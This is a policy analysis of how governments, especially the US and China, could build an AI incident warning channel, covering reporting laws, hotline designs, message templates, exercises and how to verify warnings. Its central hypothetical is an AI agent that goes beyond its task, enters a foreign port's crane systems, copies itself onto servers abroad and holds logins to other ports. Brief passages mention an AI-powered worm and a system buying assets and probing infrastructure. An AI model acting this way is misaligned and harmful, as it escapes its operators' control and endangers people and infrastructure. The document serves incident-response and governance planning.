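Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The EU's code of practice turns "undue delay" into numbers. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. After becoming aware of an incident, a signatory has:

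- two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of model weights,
- ten days for a death,
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) think that companies share information sooner when deadlines are graduated and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But two days is slow for a warning meant to prevent a misreading, because B's leaders would have finished arguing about the cranes before the developer's report was due.

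Article 73 places a separate duty on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that controls the safety of a power grid. They must report to national authorities within similar deadlines, and may send an incomplete first report. The article was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 or later, and Article 73 will have little effect until those rules start. A freight-booking agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

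OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, according to GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. So the EU had a legal right to be told about an accident at a San Francisco company, while California's government says it had no such right. OpenAI says it also informed law enforcement and other government authorities, but this was voluntary.

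The EU also has the clearest legal route for passing a report abroad. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the Act, which allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. They have sharing with the United States in mind. The article does not exclude China, but a European official would probably hesitate to send an American company's confidential information to Beijing.

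### China

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. But the plan is mainly for officials, and seems to set no separate deadline for AI developers. A September 2025 guide from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, is more practical. This voluntary guide sorts generative AI accidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

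In China, the binding deadlines come from the Cyberspace Administration's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other companies must report one to their provincial cyberspace office within four hours. An incident that causes losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000) is serious enough to report. The provincial office must then pass the most serious cases to Beijing within an hour. A company that does not yet know the cause reports what it knows and adds the rest later.

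On paper, China's rules require much faster reporting than any in the United States or Europe. If A were China and the freight company's own servers had failed, officials in Beijing could have known by morning. But the rules concern damage to networks in China, so a company whose agent has stopped cranes in another country, while its own network runs normally, may not have to report it. Wei and Heim note that an older duty, in the 2023 generative AI rules, concerns illegal content, so it does not cover the port accident either.

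No published Chinese procedure covers sending such a report to another state. Since 2021, China has also barred researchers and companies there from sharing details of an unpublished software flaw with foreigners other than the product's maker. The freight company's engineers could tell the maker of the port's software about the flaw, but not B's national response team. Any faster warning would have to come from the Chinese government.

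### What companies tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, separates three activities that people often confuse. Its slides for a May 2026 workshop, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), define each one. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments so that they can learn from each other. Incident reporting is a formal notice from a company to an authority, within a deadline, after something has happened. Incident response is containing and repairing the damage while it is still going on.

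At the port, engineers who cancel the agent's logins are doing incident response, and a lawyer who fills in the AI Office's form is doing incident reporting. Telling other laboratories how the agent got into the port's computers is information sharing. A report does not stop misuse of the cranes, and the Forum rightly warns in its slides against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond.

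The Forum's members exchange details of flaws such as jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its safeguards), threats such as attempts to break into a model, and worrying capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The companies that have signed the agreement include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use it in practice. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, and it advises against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. That advice is sound for a final report, but on the first night a government needs whatever the company knows.

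Private exchange of safety warnings can fail even when everyone means well. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misread its instructions on the approach to Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that they had not previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

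Matias and Zhang also want independent reporting for models that no laboratory monitors. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that changes its strategy from one device to the next. If the freight company had built its agent on such a model, the first report would have to come from the company, its cloud provider or the port.

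### How companies and countries compare

American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) summarises a review of thirty AI companies in the two countries. In December 2025, 60% of the American companies and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products or users. The programme behind the review is not neutral, since it campaigns for an "open world", led by the United States, to win the AI race. The published summary gives no method and does not say how many of the thirty companies were Chinese. More importantly, the review counted what companies publish, so a Chinese company could report every incident to its cyberspace office within four hours and still be counted among those that published no detailed information.

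*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led assessment from the World Internet Conference, rated 24 countries, including the United States and China, on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. Each indicator combined several simpler questions, 130 in all. For incident reporting, the assessors asked whether a country has an official channel, a legal duty to report and coverage of near misses, and whether its officials have handled any specific incidents. They then placed the country in one of five tiers, with the top two meaning "relatively stable arrangements".

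| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries in the top two tiers |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Emergency response and later review | Around 40% |
| Notifying other countries, sharing cases and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |

A quarter of the 24 countries is six. The conference is close to the Chinese government, and Chinese technology companies contributed. But foreign academics did too, and the results do not obviously favor anyone. The bigger weakness is the reliance on public documents, which show whether a country has a reporting rule but not whether companies obey it. California would get credit for SB 53 on this measure, although the law missed the summer's best-known accident. Still, both comparisons suggest that most governments cannot yet count on companies to tell them about their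 AI accidents.

### Why companies hold back

A candid report may reveal an unreleased model's abilities and how the company tests it, so California and the EU keep reports confidential. This may satisfy a company while the report stays with its own government, but the company will worry much more if its government passes the report to a country with competing laboratories. A first warning to another state needs very little of this material, because that state's engineers do not need to know how the developer trained the model.

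Lawyers worry that exchanges between competitors could violate antitrust law, because a discussion of what a model can do may lead to one about when to release it. The Forum limits its agreement to risks to national security and public safety. In 2015, Congress gave companies a temporary antitrust exemption for sharing signs of cyberattacks, but the exemption does not clearly cover a report of how a company's own model misbehaved.

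Secrecy can also keep a report inside the government. If the National Security Agency adds its own intelligence, the report becomes classified, and officials cannot simply forward it to Beijing. American intelligence agencies address this with a "tearline", a line in a report below which the author writes a version fit for wider release. An official could do the same when first drafting an AI warning, which is quicker than removing the secrets later.

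Fear of blame is probably the hardest obstacle to reporting. Hoefer observes that an honest account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next accident. Aviation partly solved this problem after the TWA crash. Since 1976, pilots have been able to send reports of their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can usually avoid a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) penalty for an unintended violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

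The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups, from pilots to airport staff. Wei and Heim see this variety as a strength, because different people notice different things. In the FAA's records of aircraft hitting wildlife, reports from air traffic staff made up 7% of the total and added details to another 7%. A reporting system for AI incidents could likewise take reports from cloud companies, customers and victims as well as developers.

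The federal advice to limit liability offers weaker protection than aviation's reporting system. It lasts only a year and comes from regulators, whereas NASA has no power to punish a pilot. It also doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state officials. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the OpenAI attack, which the company itself disclosed. GovAI recommends testing a legal "safe harbour" for early, candid reports, alongside independent investigations of the most serious cases.

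A careless company could file a report just to avoid punishment. Aviation's exclusions prevent much of this, and an AI version could protect reports of near misses while leaving companies liable for actual harm. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and anyone who follows the industry could guess which one sent a report. NASA can easily hide who sent a report because it receives them from a great many pilots.

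### Whether a channel between states has to wait

If Washington promised Beijing a warning within an hour, keeping that promise would depend on companies that have no clear legal duty to tell Washington anything. State A's officials might also deny in good faith that the intrusion came from A because the freight company had not called them yet. State B would then be more suspicious of A's next message.

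These are good reasons to delay a strict deadline, but not to delay the channel. B can question A without any reporting law. Hugging Face knew about the attack on its systems before OpenAI had traced it, and in the port case B would know about the cranes before A did. Once B has asked, A's officials know what to look for and can start calling companies. While their knowledge is incomplete, they can limit the damage by telling B which companies they have asked and which have not answered.

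International rules have also come before national capacity in the past. The Health Regulations took effect in 2007 and gave states five years to build the surveillance that reporting depends on. Most states asked for more time when the deadline came in 2012, and some health ministries are still not ready. The rules were useful even before the deadline, as when the United States reported the new influenza virus in 2009.

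An early agreement could, however, make companies more reluctant to report incidents if they fear that whatever they tell the US government will reach the Chinese government. Each government should therefore decide in advance what it may pass on, and tell its companies. Under a sensible rule, it would share the facts that defenders need but withhold the company's name and anything about the model's design, unless the company agrees or lives are at risk.

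A government also needs much less at home than a mature reporting system. At a minimum, it needs contacts it can reach at night at the main AI developers and cloud companies, and the legal power to get a quick answer from them. These companies would not include the freight company, but would probably include the one renting it servers.

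## Who would run an AI incident channel and what it would carry

Once the freight company or its cloud provider has told A's government what happened, an office in A has to write to an office in B. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has said which offices those would be. Researchers have published at least six designs for such a channel since 2021. The designs differ on whether the armed forces should take part, whether warnings should be mandatory, and whether anyone besides the two governments should receive them.

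### Six designs

The oldest design concerned military robots. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence, suggested an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement based on the rules that the American and Soviet navies adopted in 1972. According to Ruhl, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, then developed the idea with money from a fund that Ruhl manages. CNAS (2024) recommended measures for uncrewed ships and aircraft, including standard signals, zones that armed craft would stay out of, and a way to show that operators have lost control of a craft. Ships that cannot steer already signal this by hoisting two black balls by day or showing two red lights at night.

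Such a signal needs no office in either state, and CNAS thought the United States could benefit from adopting measures like these even without Chinese agreement. But the signal works only if the other side can see the craft. B's engineers see only logins and commands, so somebody in A has to tell them what is issuing the commands.

In 2024 Ruhl proposed an AI Incidents Measures Agreement, modelled on the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents. It would cover civilian frontier models as well as military systems and could use a new hotline or the existing ones. Ruhl also suggested that each country give notice of major training runs and new military AI systems, much as the 1971 agreement requires for some missile launches. For training runs, Ruhl pointed to an American executive order that required companies to report them to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025,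 so the United States would now be promising China information that companies may not have given it.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has published two designs, and Karson Elmgren worked on both. The provisional recommendations by Karson and Koh describe a narrow, voluntary line between civilian agencies for urgent technical facts. The later proposal, by Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is for a standing body on the pattern of the two militaries' maritime talks. It would have four functions:

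1. developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents,
2. routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules,
3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents,
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing it.

Appointed representatives would lead a coordinating group with subgroups for technical officials, industry and cyber security. The two governments would introduce the parts in phases. The two IAPS designs complement each other, since the third function would produce the procedures the line needs. But the governments should probably not take the functions in the order listed, because cyber diplomats spent years on shared definitions and gave up, while their contact lists and message templates went ahead.

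In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed less than this. They wanted specialists to meet regularly to discuss how to test models and make them safer, with no bargaining, and "perhaps with a commitment to reach out" between meetings if something urgent happened. In July they thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to expect from the next phase of talks. Ten weeks later the governments agreed on a channel but no red lines, so the forecast was about half right.

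The most ambitious design is in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The first of its five proposals is an "AI red phone". Another is a regular working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations on how to slow development of the most capable models until methods of controlling them catch up. The Center concedes that hotlines between the two countries have a mixed history.

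| Design | Host | Scope | Duty to notify | Members | Routine work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement, as developed by CNAS | Armed forces | Uncrewed military craft | Signal when operators lose control | US and China, with changes to wider sea and air rules | Standard signals in everyday encounters |
| Ruhl | Open; new or existing line | Civilian and military AI | Yes, on the 1971 model | US and China | A habit of using the line |
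| Karson and Koh | Foreign ministries with technical agencies | Urgent shared dangers; no state attacks | Voluntary | US and China; more later if conditions allow | Regular non-emergency messages |
| Godek and Elmgren | Appointed representatives and subgroups | Civilian and military AI | Depends on the procedures agreed | US and China | Definitions, information sharing, reviews |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Senior officials with technical experts | A short list of technical risks | At most a promise to make contact | US and China; perhaps a wider network later | Exchange of testing methods and safeguards |
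| Center for American Progress | Open | Urgent safety concerns, especially loss of control | None stated | US and China, after consulting allies | Working group on the pace of development |
| The September 2026 agreement | Not announced | "SI incidents" or "AI incidents" | None | US and China | The AI dialogue |

### Diplomats and engineers

Karson and Koh give the most detailed answer on who would host the channel. In the United States, the State Department would lead, with support from CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models. The State Department already runs a nuclear risk reduction centre around the clock, and it has a new Bureau of Emerging Threats that should deal with AI models capable of serious cyberattacks. CAISI knows the models and the companies. The nuclear centre has a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy, and an AI centre could similarly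 have a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI.

China's foreign ministry would be the natural counterpart of the State Department. Sun Xiaobo, the head of its arms control department, has co-chaired AI talks with Britain. The ministry lacks technical staff, so Karson and Koh pair it with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. The Cyberspace Administration is also close to the political leadership. Karson and Koh suggest it as an alternative lead and hope the agency could pass a warning to engineers without first sending it up the political chain.

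Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives reasons to doubt that any such pairing would work yet. It describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, in which the people who understand frontier models are not the people who can make decisions. CAISI has the most expertise in testing the models but little authority. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026 because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but an intelligence service is an awkward choice for talks with Beijing. The Energy Department has the best experts on nuclear dangers and has tested Anthropic's models in top-secret conditions since 2024. In China, at least eight ministries, agencies and services have some claim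 on the subject, but none has a clear mandate to judge the risks of frontier models.

This argument is about a dialogue on testing and releasing models, which is harder than sending a warning. To tell B that the crane failure came from a company's software, a duty officer needs only permission to send a standard form, which leaders can give in advance, and not the power to block a model's release. Authority matters more an hour later, when B asks A to have the copies shut down. Neither the State Department nor CAISI can order a cloud company to do that, though the Cyberspace Administration probably can within China.

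A further problem on the American side is that companies are now supposed to report incidents to the White House task force. The State Department's duty officers would therefore learn of an accident second-hand unless they automatically received a copy of each report.

The Treasury has led so far. Bessent himself proposed the alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). He has the president's confidence, but Asia Society notes that Treasury has not traditionally been an important agency on AI and that his staff is small. Treasury could keep leading the dialogue while the State Department runs the line at night.

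The failed Geneva talks in 2024 are usually cited as evidence that the choice of people matters, though accounts of them differ. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports, as do MacCarthy and Schonander, that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society instead describes the American delegation as generalists, because officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led it. According to Geopolitechs, China's Cyberspace Administration also took part, but only in a supporting role. Having the right agency present was evidently not enough. Officials without the authority to answer for their agency add little, and they would add even less if they were staffing an incident channel at night.

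The pairing that Karson and Koh propose is still the best of the published options, mainly because one of its four members already has staff on duty overnight. Each leadership would also have to authorise its duty office in writing to send the standard form without asking first, and each office would need to be able to reach, at any hour, a named official with legal power over companies.

### Sceptics

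Few critics object to a hotline itself. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the free-market R Street Institute, supports channels for managing crises but opposes enforceable limits on AI. It warns that the talks could drift from crisis management to such limits, as past talks grew into the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and the Biological Weapons Convention.

That worry has some basis, because the Center for American Progress wants the red phone to be a first step towards slowing development. Anyone who mainly wants the phone should keep the two separate, because supporting a duty officer as part of the Center's package also means supporting a slowdown, which is the subject Washington is least willing to discuss.

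Others distrust Beijing's motives. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reports that American hawks think China gains from drawn-out talks that change nothing, defines terms such as "controllable" in its own way, and poorly enforced its earlier promises on cyber theft and trade. Kimmel grants much of this but thinks there are still dangers that both countries want to avoid. The objection is also weaker against a channel than against a treaty, because if China never sends a warning, the United States has spent only the salaries of a few duty officers. The greater danger is that Washington comes to rely on the channel and takes China's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

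Kimmel also asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for talks between the governments. The seven former American officials thought talks were more likely than not to be productive on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The six participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. All 13 were Kimmel's contacts or people they referred, so the ratings are weak evidence of what experts in general think. But the split is believable, since the more pessimistic group was the one that had taken part in official negotiations with China.

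Beijing might also ask for something in return. Carnegie wants Washington to reject any exchange of advanced chips for safety promises. Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear accidents about equally, because then neither can demand concessions for keeping the channel open. Chinese state television set two conditions for the September talks. The two sides had to separate genuine security threats from competition, and Washington had to show that any rules would bind American companies equally. An accident channel meets both conditions fairly easily if each side must give the other the same warnings.

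### A new line or an existing one

Karson and Koh want a dedicated channel because the existing lines fall short in speed, expertise, procedures and political resilience. Only speed is related to equipment, but most of the delay comes from the 48-hour rule for defence calls, which the governments could change. Experts and standard forms would improve any line, and a new cable would not protect the channel from politics.

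Ruhl argues for using the existing lines mainly because the two countries need to get into the habit of answering them. But those lines end in leaders' offices and defence ministries, which have no use for a list of compromised port accounts. The two governments should therefore create a pair of duty offices to receive such information, connected by an ordinary secure text link, and keep the leaders' hotline for matters the offices fail to settle. The American office could share a building and night staff with the nuclear centre, especially if Congress passes the bill that would put a Mandarin linguist on every shift. China would have to build more of its office from scratch.

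### Civilian or military hosts

Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are usually the first to suffer in a political crisis, and the record supports them. Ruhl wants military systems included and gives the example of an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Godek and Elmgren would include military and civilian cyber officials in their subgroups, and would adapt the existing defence talks and telephone link to cover military AI in the physical world. Those talks and that link would suit a case like Ruhl's drone, because the officers involved already deal with collisions at sea.

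The port accident is harder to assign to a civilian or military channel. It is entirely civilian in A, but the people most likely to overreact are in B's defence ministry, and a message sent through a civilian host might not reach them until morning. The civilian office should therefore copy every urgent notice to its own defence ministry at once. If the military line also carries a message about the accident, both messages should have the same reference number so that B's admirals and B's cyber agency can tell they describe one event.

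A military deputy at the duty office could arrange this in Washington, but in Beijing only an order from the top leadership could guarantee that the copy arrives.

### Two members or many

All the recent designs start with the United States and China, which lead in frontier models. Karson and Koh argue that with fewer parties there is less to coordinate and there are fewer competing agendas. That is a good reason for only two governments to negotiate the form, but a weaker reason to send it only to those two, because the dangerous copies of the freight agent are running in other countries and can reach ports in still others.

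Ruhl describes a hypothetical incident that a two-member hotline could not resolve. A laboratory in a third state trains a powerful system, which starts buying up assets on the world's stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure. Beijing might hear of it first and call Washington, but neither could do much without the third state's help.

The international network of AI safety institutes is the closest thing to a wider technical community. The institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, and they launched the network in November 2024 to share research and testing methods. Their staff could come to know each other and answer each other's messages about AI incidents, as emergency response teams do for cyberattacks. But the network does not include China. MacCarthy and Schonander see it as a model for a later, wider group that would stay strictly out of regulation.

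Chinese institutions tend to prefer the United Nations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), written for the World Internet Conference, calls for a UN-centred system and lists the parts that already exist, including a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The panel writes assessments and the dialogue is a series of meetings, so neither has staff to receive a warning at night. Sandia National Laboratories noted in 2025 that American and Chinese policy statements disagree about the role of bodies like the UN. China has since launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Trump administration is unlikely to send warnings through either that organization or the UN.

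Most countries build no frontier models but have ports, banks and hospitals that an escaped agent could damage, and many also have data centres. They would receive far more warnings than they sent, so they have little to offer in a negotiation. But in the port case, one of them may be the only state that can legally switch off a server. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, notes that containing a system spread across borders requires either coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty. If A's cyber agency broke into a server in country C to delete a copy of the agent, C would this time be right to see an intrusion by a foreign government.

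European cyberattack figures give a rough idea of how many messages a wider channel might carry, although cyberattacks are not AI accidents. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 attacks in the year to June 2024. Of these, 322 (about 3%) affected more than one member state, or about six a week. Most of those would fall far below any sensible threshold for sending a message, so a staffed office could probably cope.

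The best compromise is a channel that two states run and that also sends warnings to others. A and B would have to send each other the full message. They would also have to send a shorter one to any state where the agent is running or may strike next. It would list the accounts and addresses that concern that state but leave out details of the software flaw, since every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The UN's directory of cyber contacts could supply many of the recipients' contact details. Neither A nor B should be able to veto such a warning, because a veto would leave a country with a port but no laboratory dependent on the goodwill of two rivals.

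### The message from A

Suppose that the freight company rang A's duty office at 3:20 in the morning, B's time, half an hour after cancelling the agent's access. At 3:55 the office sends this:

| Field | First message | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Urgent. First report on this incident. Not an exercise. | Known |
| Event | An AI agent entered the booking and crane systems of a container port in B. The cranes stopped at about 2:00. | Known |
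| Origin | A private freight company in A was running the agent. | Known |
| Government role | A's government did not order or approve this. The defence ministry and the cyber agency have checked their own operations. Other checks continue. | Known for two bodies, believed for the rest |
| Cause | The company told the agent to shorten waiting times. It seems to have reached the cranes through a flaw in the port's software. | Instruction known, flaw suspected |
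| Control | The company cancelled the agent's access at 2:50. Copies are running on rented servers outside A, perhaps four of them. A cannot yet confirm that anyone can stop them. | Copies known, number suspected |
| Next danger | Two copies hold logins to two other ports, named here. A is warning both. | Known |
| Protective details | Accounts to disable and network addresses to block (list attached). | Known |
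| Software flaw | The part of the port's software to isolate. The method of entry goes only to the software's maker. | Method withheld |
| Company and model | A has both names. | Withheld |
| Requests | Confirm receipt. Save the port's logs. Name an engineer whom A's engineers can call. | |
| Next message | By 4:55, even if nothing has changed. | |

B's leaders will read the field on the government's role first, but that field is hard to fit into Karson and Koh's design, which excludes attribution from the channel. Excluding accusations makes sense, because if either side could use the line to blame the other, it would soon carry little else. But A has to be able to describe its own role, or the message cannot prevent a misreading. The rule should bar only accusations against the other state, so that each state can still report its own part.

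That field is also the easiest to get wrong. A duty officer will want to write that nobody in A's government was involved, but can't know that at 3:55. If an intelligence service turned out to have been using the same freight company as cover, B would disbelieve A's later messages. It is safer to name the bodies that have checked, even though this sounds weaker.

A withholds the company's name so that other companies will still report incidents, and it withholds the method of entry so that B's own hackers cannot use it. The form has no field for fault or compensation. The underlying agreement should state that sending a notice is not an admission of liability. Otherwise, A's lawyers will delay the first message while they edit it.

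Karson and Koh suggest building the template from existing work, such as the OECD's reporting framework and the harm categories from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These are good sources for wording, but they are meant for classifying incidents afterwards, so A can leave most of their categories for the review.

### From receipt to review

B's duty officer should reply within minutes with a set phrase confirming that a person has read the message. The phrase must not imply that B accepts the explanation, because the officer would then need permission to send it. The officer passes the upper half of the form to B's leaders and defence ministry, and the attached list to the national response team.

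B then sends numbered questions: (1) Did the agent copy any of the port's data? (2) Is one of the copies running inside B? (3) Why did A's navy change course at one o'clock? A can answer the first with "not yet known", which the rules should accept as a proper answer. It can answer the second from the cloud company's records. The third belongs on the military line, and A's officer should say so and pass it on. If the AI office tries to answer for the navy, it will be slow and probably wrong, and the channel will no longer be limited to the narrow subject that makes it usable.

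At 4:55, A sends its promised update, which corrects the number of copies from four to six. B should expect corrections like this as a normal part of the exchange.

Requests for help go in both directions. A's engineers need the port's logs to learn what the agent did there, and B wants the copies stopped. Both governments ask the countries where the servers are to act under their own laws. Gruetzemacher divides the response to such an incident into containing the system and then removing the threat, and warns that lifting restrictions before the second step is complete brings back the original danger. An out-of-control system may also have left dormant copies behind. A should therefore report "contained" and "closed" separately, perhaps days apart, and close the incident only when B agrees. If B still sees strange logins at the port, the incident stays open and A sends a daily update.

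Wei and Heim identify seven choices in designing a reporting system, one of which is what happens after a report. Among the designs for the United States and China, only Godek and Elmgren's makes joint review a main function. In the port case, the review could take place within two months. Officials from both sides would go through the timestamped messages to find out where each one was delayed, which facts were wrong, and whether A should have written before it knew about the copies. Engineers from the port and the freight company would attend only the technical part. The industry subgroup that Godek and Elmgren propose could arrange this.

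The two sides could write one private account of the facts, with separate paragraphs on any points where they disagree. Other ports use the same software, so their governments should get a shorter version that includes the lessons and omits the names.

### Exercises

Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency messages to keep the channel working. The simplest is a short test at irregular hours, including weekends and public holidays, which a person must answer within a few minutes. The defence telephone link has passed tests like this for years while failing in crises, so an AI channel also needs harder ones. Several times a year, one side could send an invented incident on the standard form, with some fields left empty and one filled in wrongly. The other side would have to spot the error, ask about it and get the message to somebody with the power to act. The two governments should record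 how long that last step took, because the duty desk can reply quickly even when the message is slow to reach that person.

Every exercise message has to include the word "exercise" in its first line. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a false Soviet attack because training data had got into the live system.

Real accidents can also serve as exercises. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials begin the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese ask questions. The two duty offices could fill in the form for that attack, day by day, as if the victim had been Chinese. The next exercise should use a Chinese accident, so that the same side isn't always admitting to one.

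Tsinghua CISS recommends organising the talks around three kinds of risk: misuse by people outside government, malfunctions, and broader effects on society. Each of the first two can be the subject of a yearly exercise that includes companies. At least one of these exercises should also include a third country that rents out servers but builds no frontier models. Its officials would get the short version of the warning in the middle of the night, possibly not in their own language, and would have to decide whether to switch off a customer's servers at a foreign government's request.

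## How a state could check that a warning is true

Exercises can teach B's officers to handle A's message quickly, but they don't help B's leaders decide whether to believe it. A government that had ordered the attack would deny it in much the same words A used at 3:55. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, listed mistrust among the obstacles to the system Washington proposed in September.

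Verification means checking a state's statement against evidence that can be relied on without trusting that state. The state receiving a warning could do some of this within an hour, but most of the more powerful methods exist only as research designs.

### How far a message should change B's mind

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new information should shift a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

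odds of attack afterwards = odds of attack before × (chance that an attacker would send this ÷ chance that a state with a real accident would send it)

Suppose B's analysts think there is a 40% chance that A is attacking, which is odds of 2 to 3. If attackers and states with real accidents are equally likely to send A's message, the ratio of those likelihoods is 1. Multiplying the odds by 1 leaves B's belief at 40%, however senior the sender.

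Suppose the message comes with evidence that 80% of states with a real accident could supply, but only 10% of attackers could. The fraction is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 1/8. The new odds that an attacker sent the message are 2/3 × 1/8 = 1/12, which is a probability of 1 in 13, or about 8%.

By the same numbers, a state that can't produce the evidence looks more like an attacker. 90% of attackers and 20% of states with real accidents would be unable to produce it, so the fraction is 4.5 and B's belief that it faces an attack rises to 75%. Once governments expect a certain kind of evidence, an honest state without it is worse off than if nobody had asked for it.

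| B's belief in an attack beforehand | After a bare denial | After a denial with the evidence | If A cannot supply the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 33% |
| 40% | 40% | 8% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 53% | 98% |

The bottom row shows what B might face if the two navies had already exchanged fire. Evidence that would convince B's leaders in a calm week would then leave them only slightly more than 50% sure that the warning is true.

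The 80% and 10% are illustrations, since nobody has measured how often attackers could fake such evidence. The formula still shows that a long, detailed account is weak evidence if an attacker could write it just as easily.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that a sender can send without giving anything up. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 4* of an MIT course) explains that a receiver learns nothing from cheap talk if the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. A's denial is cheap talk of this kind, because A wants B to hold its fire whether the incident was an accident or an attack.

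Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests partly overlap. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will in effect report only a range within which the truth lies. The receiver can learn more when their interests are closer.

Suppose A reports an incident's severity to B on a scale from 0 to 1, where every value is equally likely, and A wants B to treat each incident as 0.05 less serious than it is. In the standard version of the model, which Wolitzky works through, A can credibly send at most three different reports: below 0.53, between 0.53 and 0.87, and above 0.87. The ranges narrow toward the top because admitting a serious incident goes against A's interest, which makes the report easier to believe. If A wants a reduction of 0.25 or more, B learns nothing from its reports.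 Real governments don't have fixed biases like this, but the result is a good argument for a severity scale with only a few levels.

To be believed about its intentions, A has to do something that would set back a state planning an attack. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that such a signal need not harm an honest sender. In practice, though, the most prominent ways to reassure a rival also make an honest state more vulnerable, so honest states hesitate to use them. Yoder concludes that showing peaceful intentions is harder for a state than showing that it is willing to fight.

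*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal credible. They can spend money up front, for example by mobilising troops, or they can "tie their hands" with a commitment that would hurt them at home if they broke it. A's president could try the second by declaring in public that no government agency was involved. This would reassure B only if journalists or political opponents in A could expose a lie, so it would probably work better for the United States than for China. Making the declaration while A is still checking its own agencies would also be dangerous.

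*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of messages, from those the sender can freely falsify ("cheap talk") to those the sender can withhold but cannot falsify. Good evidence moves A's message closer to the second kind.

### What B can see for itself

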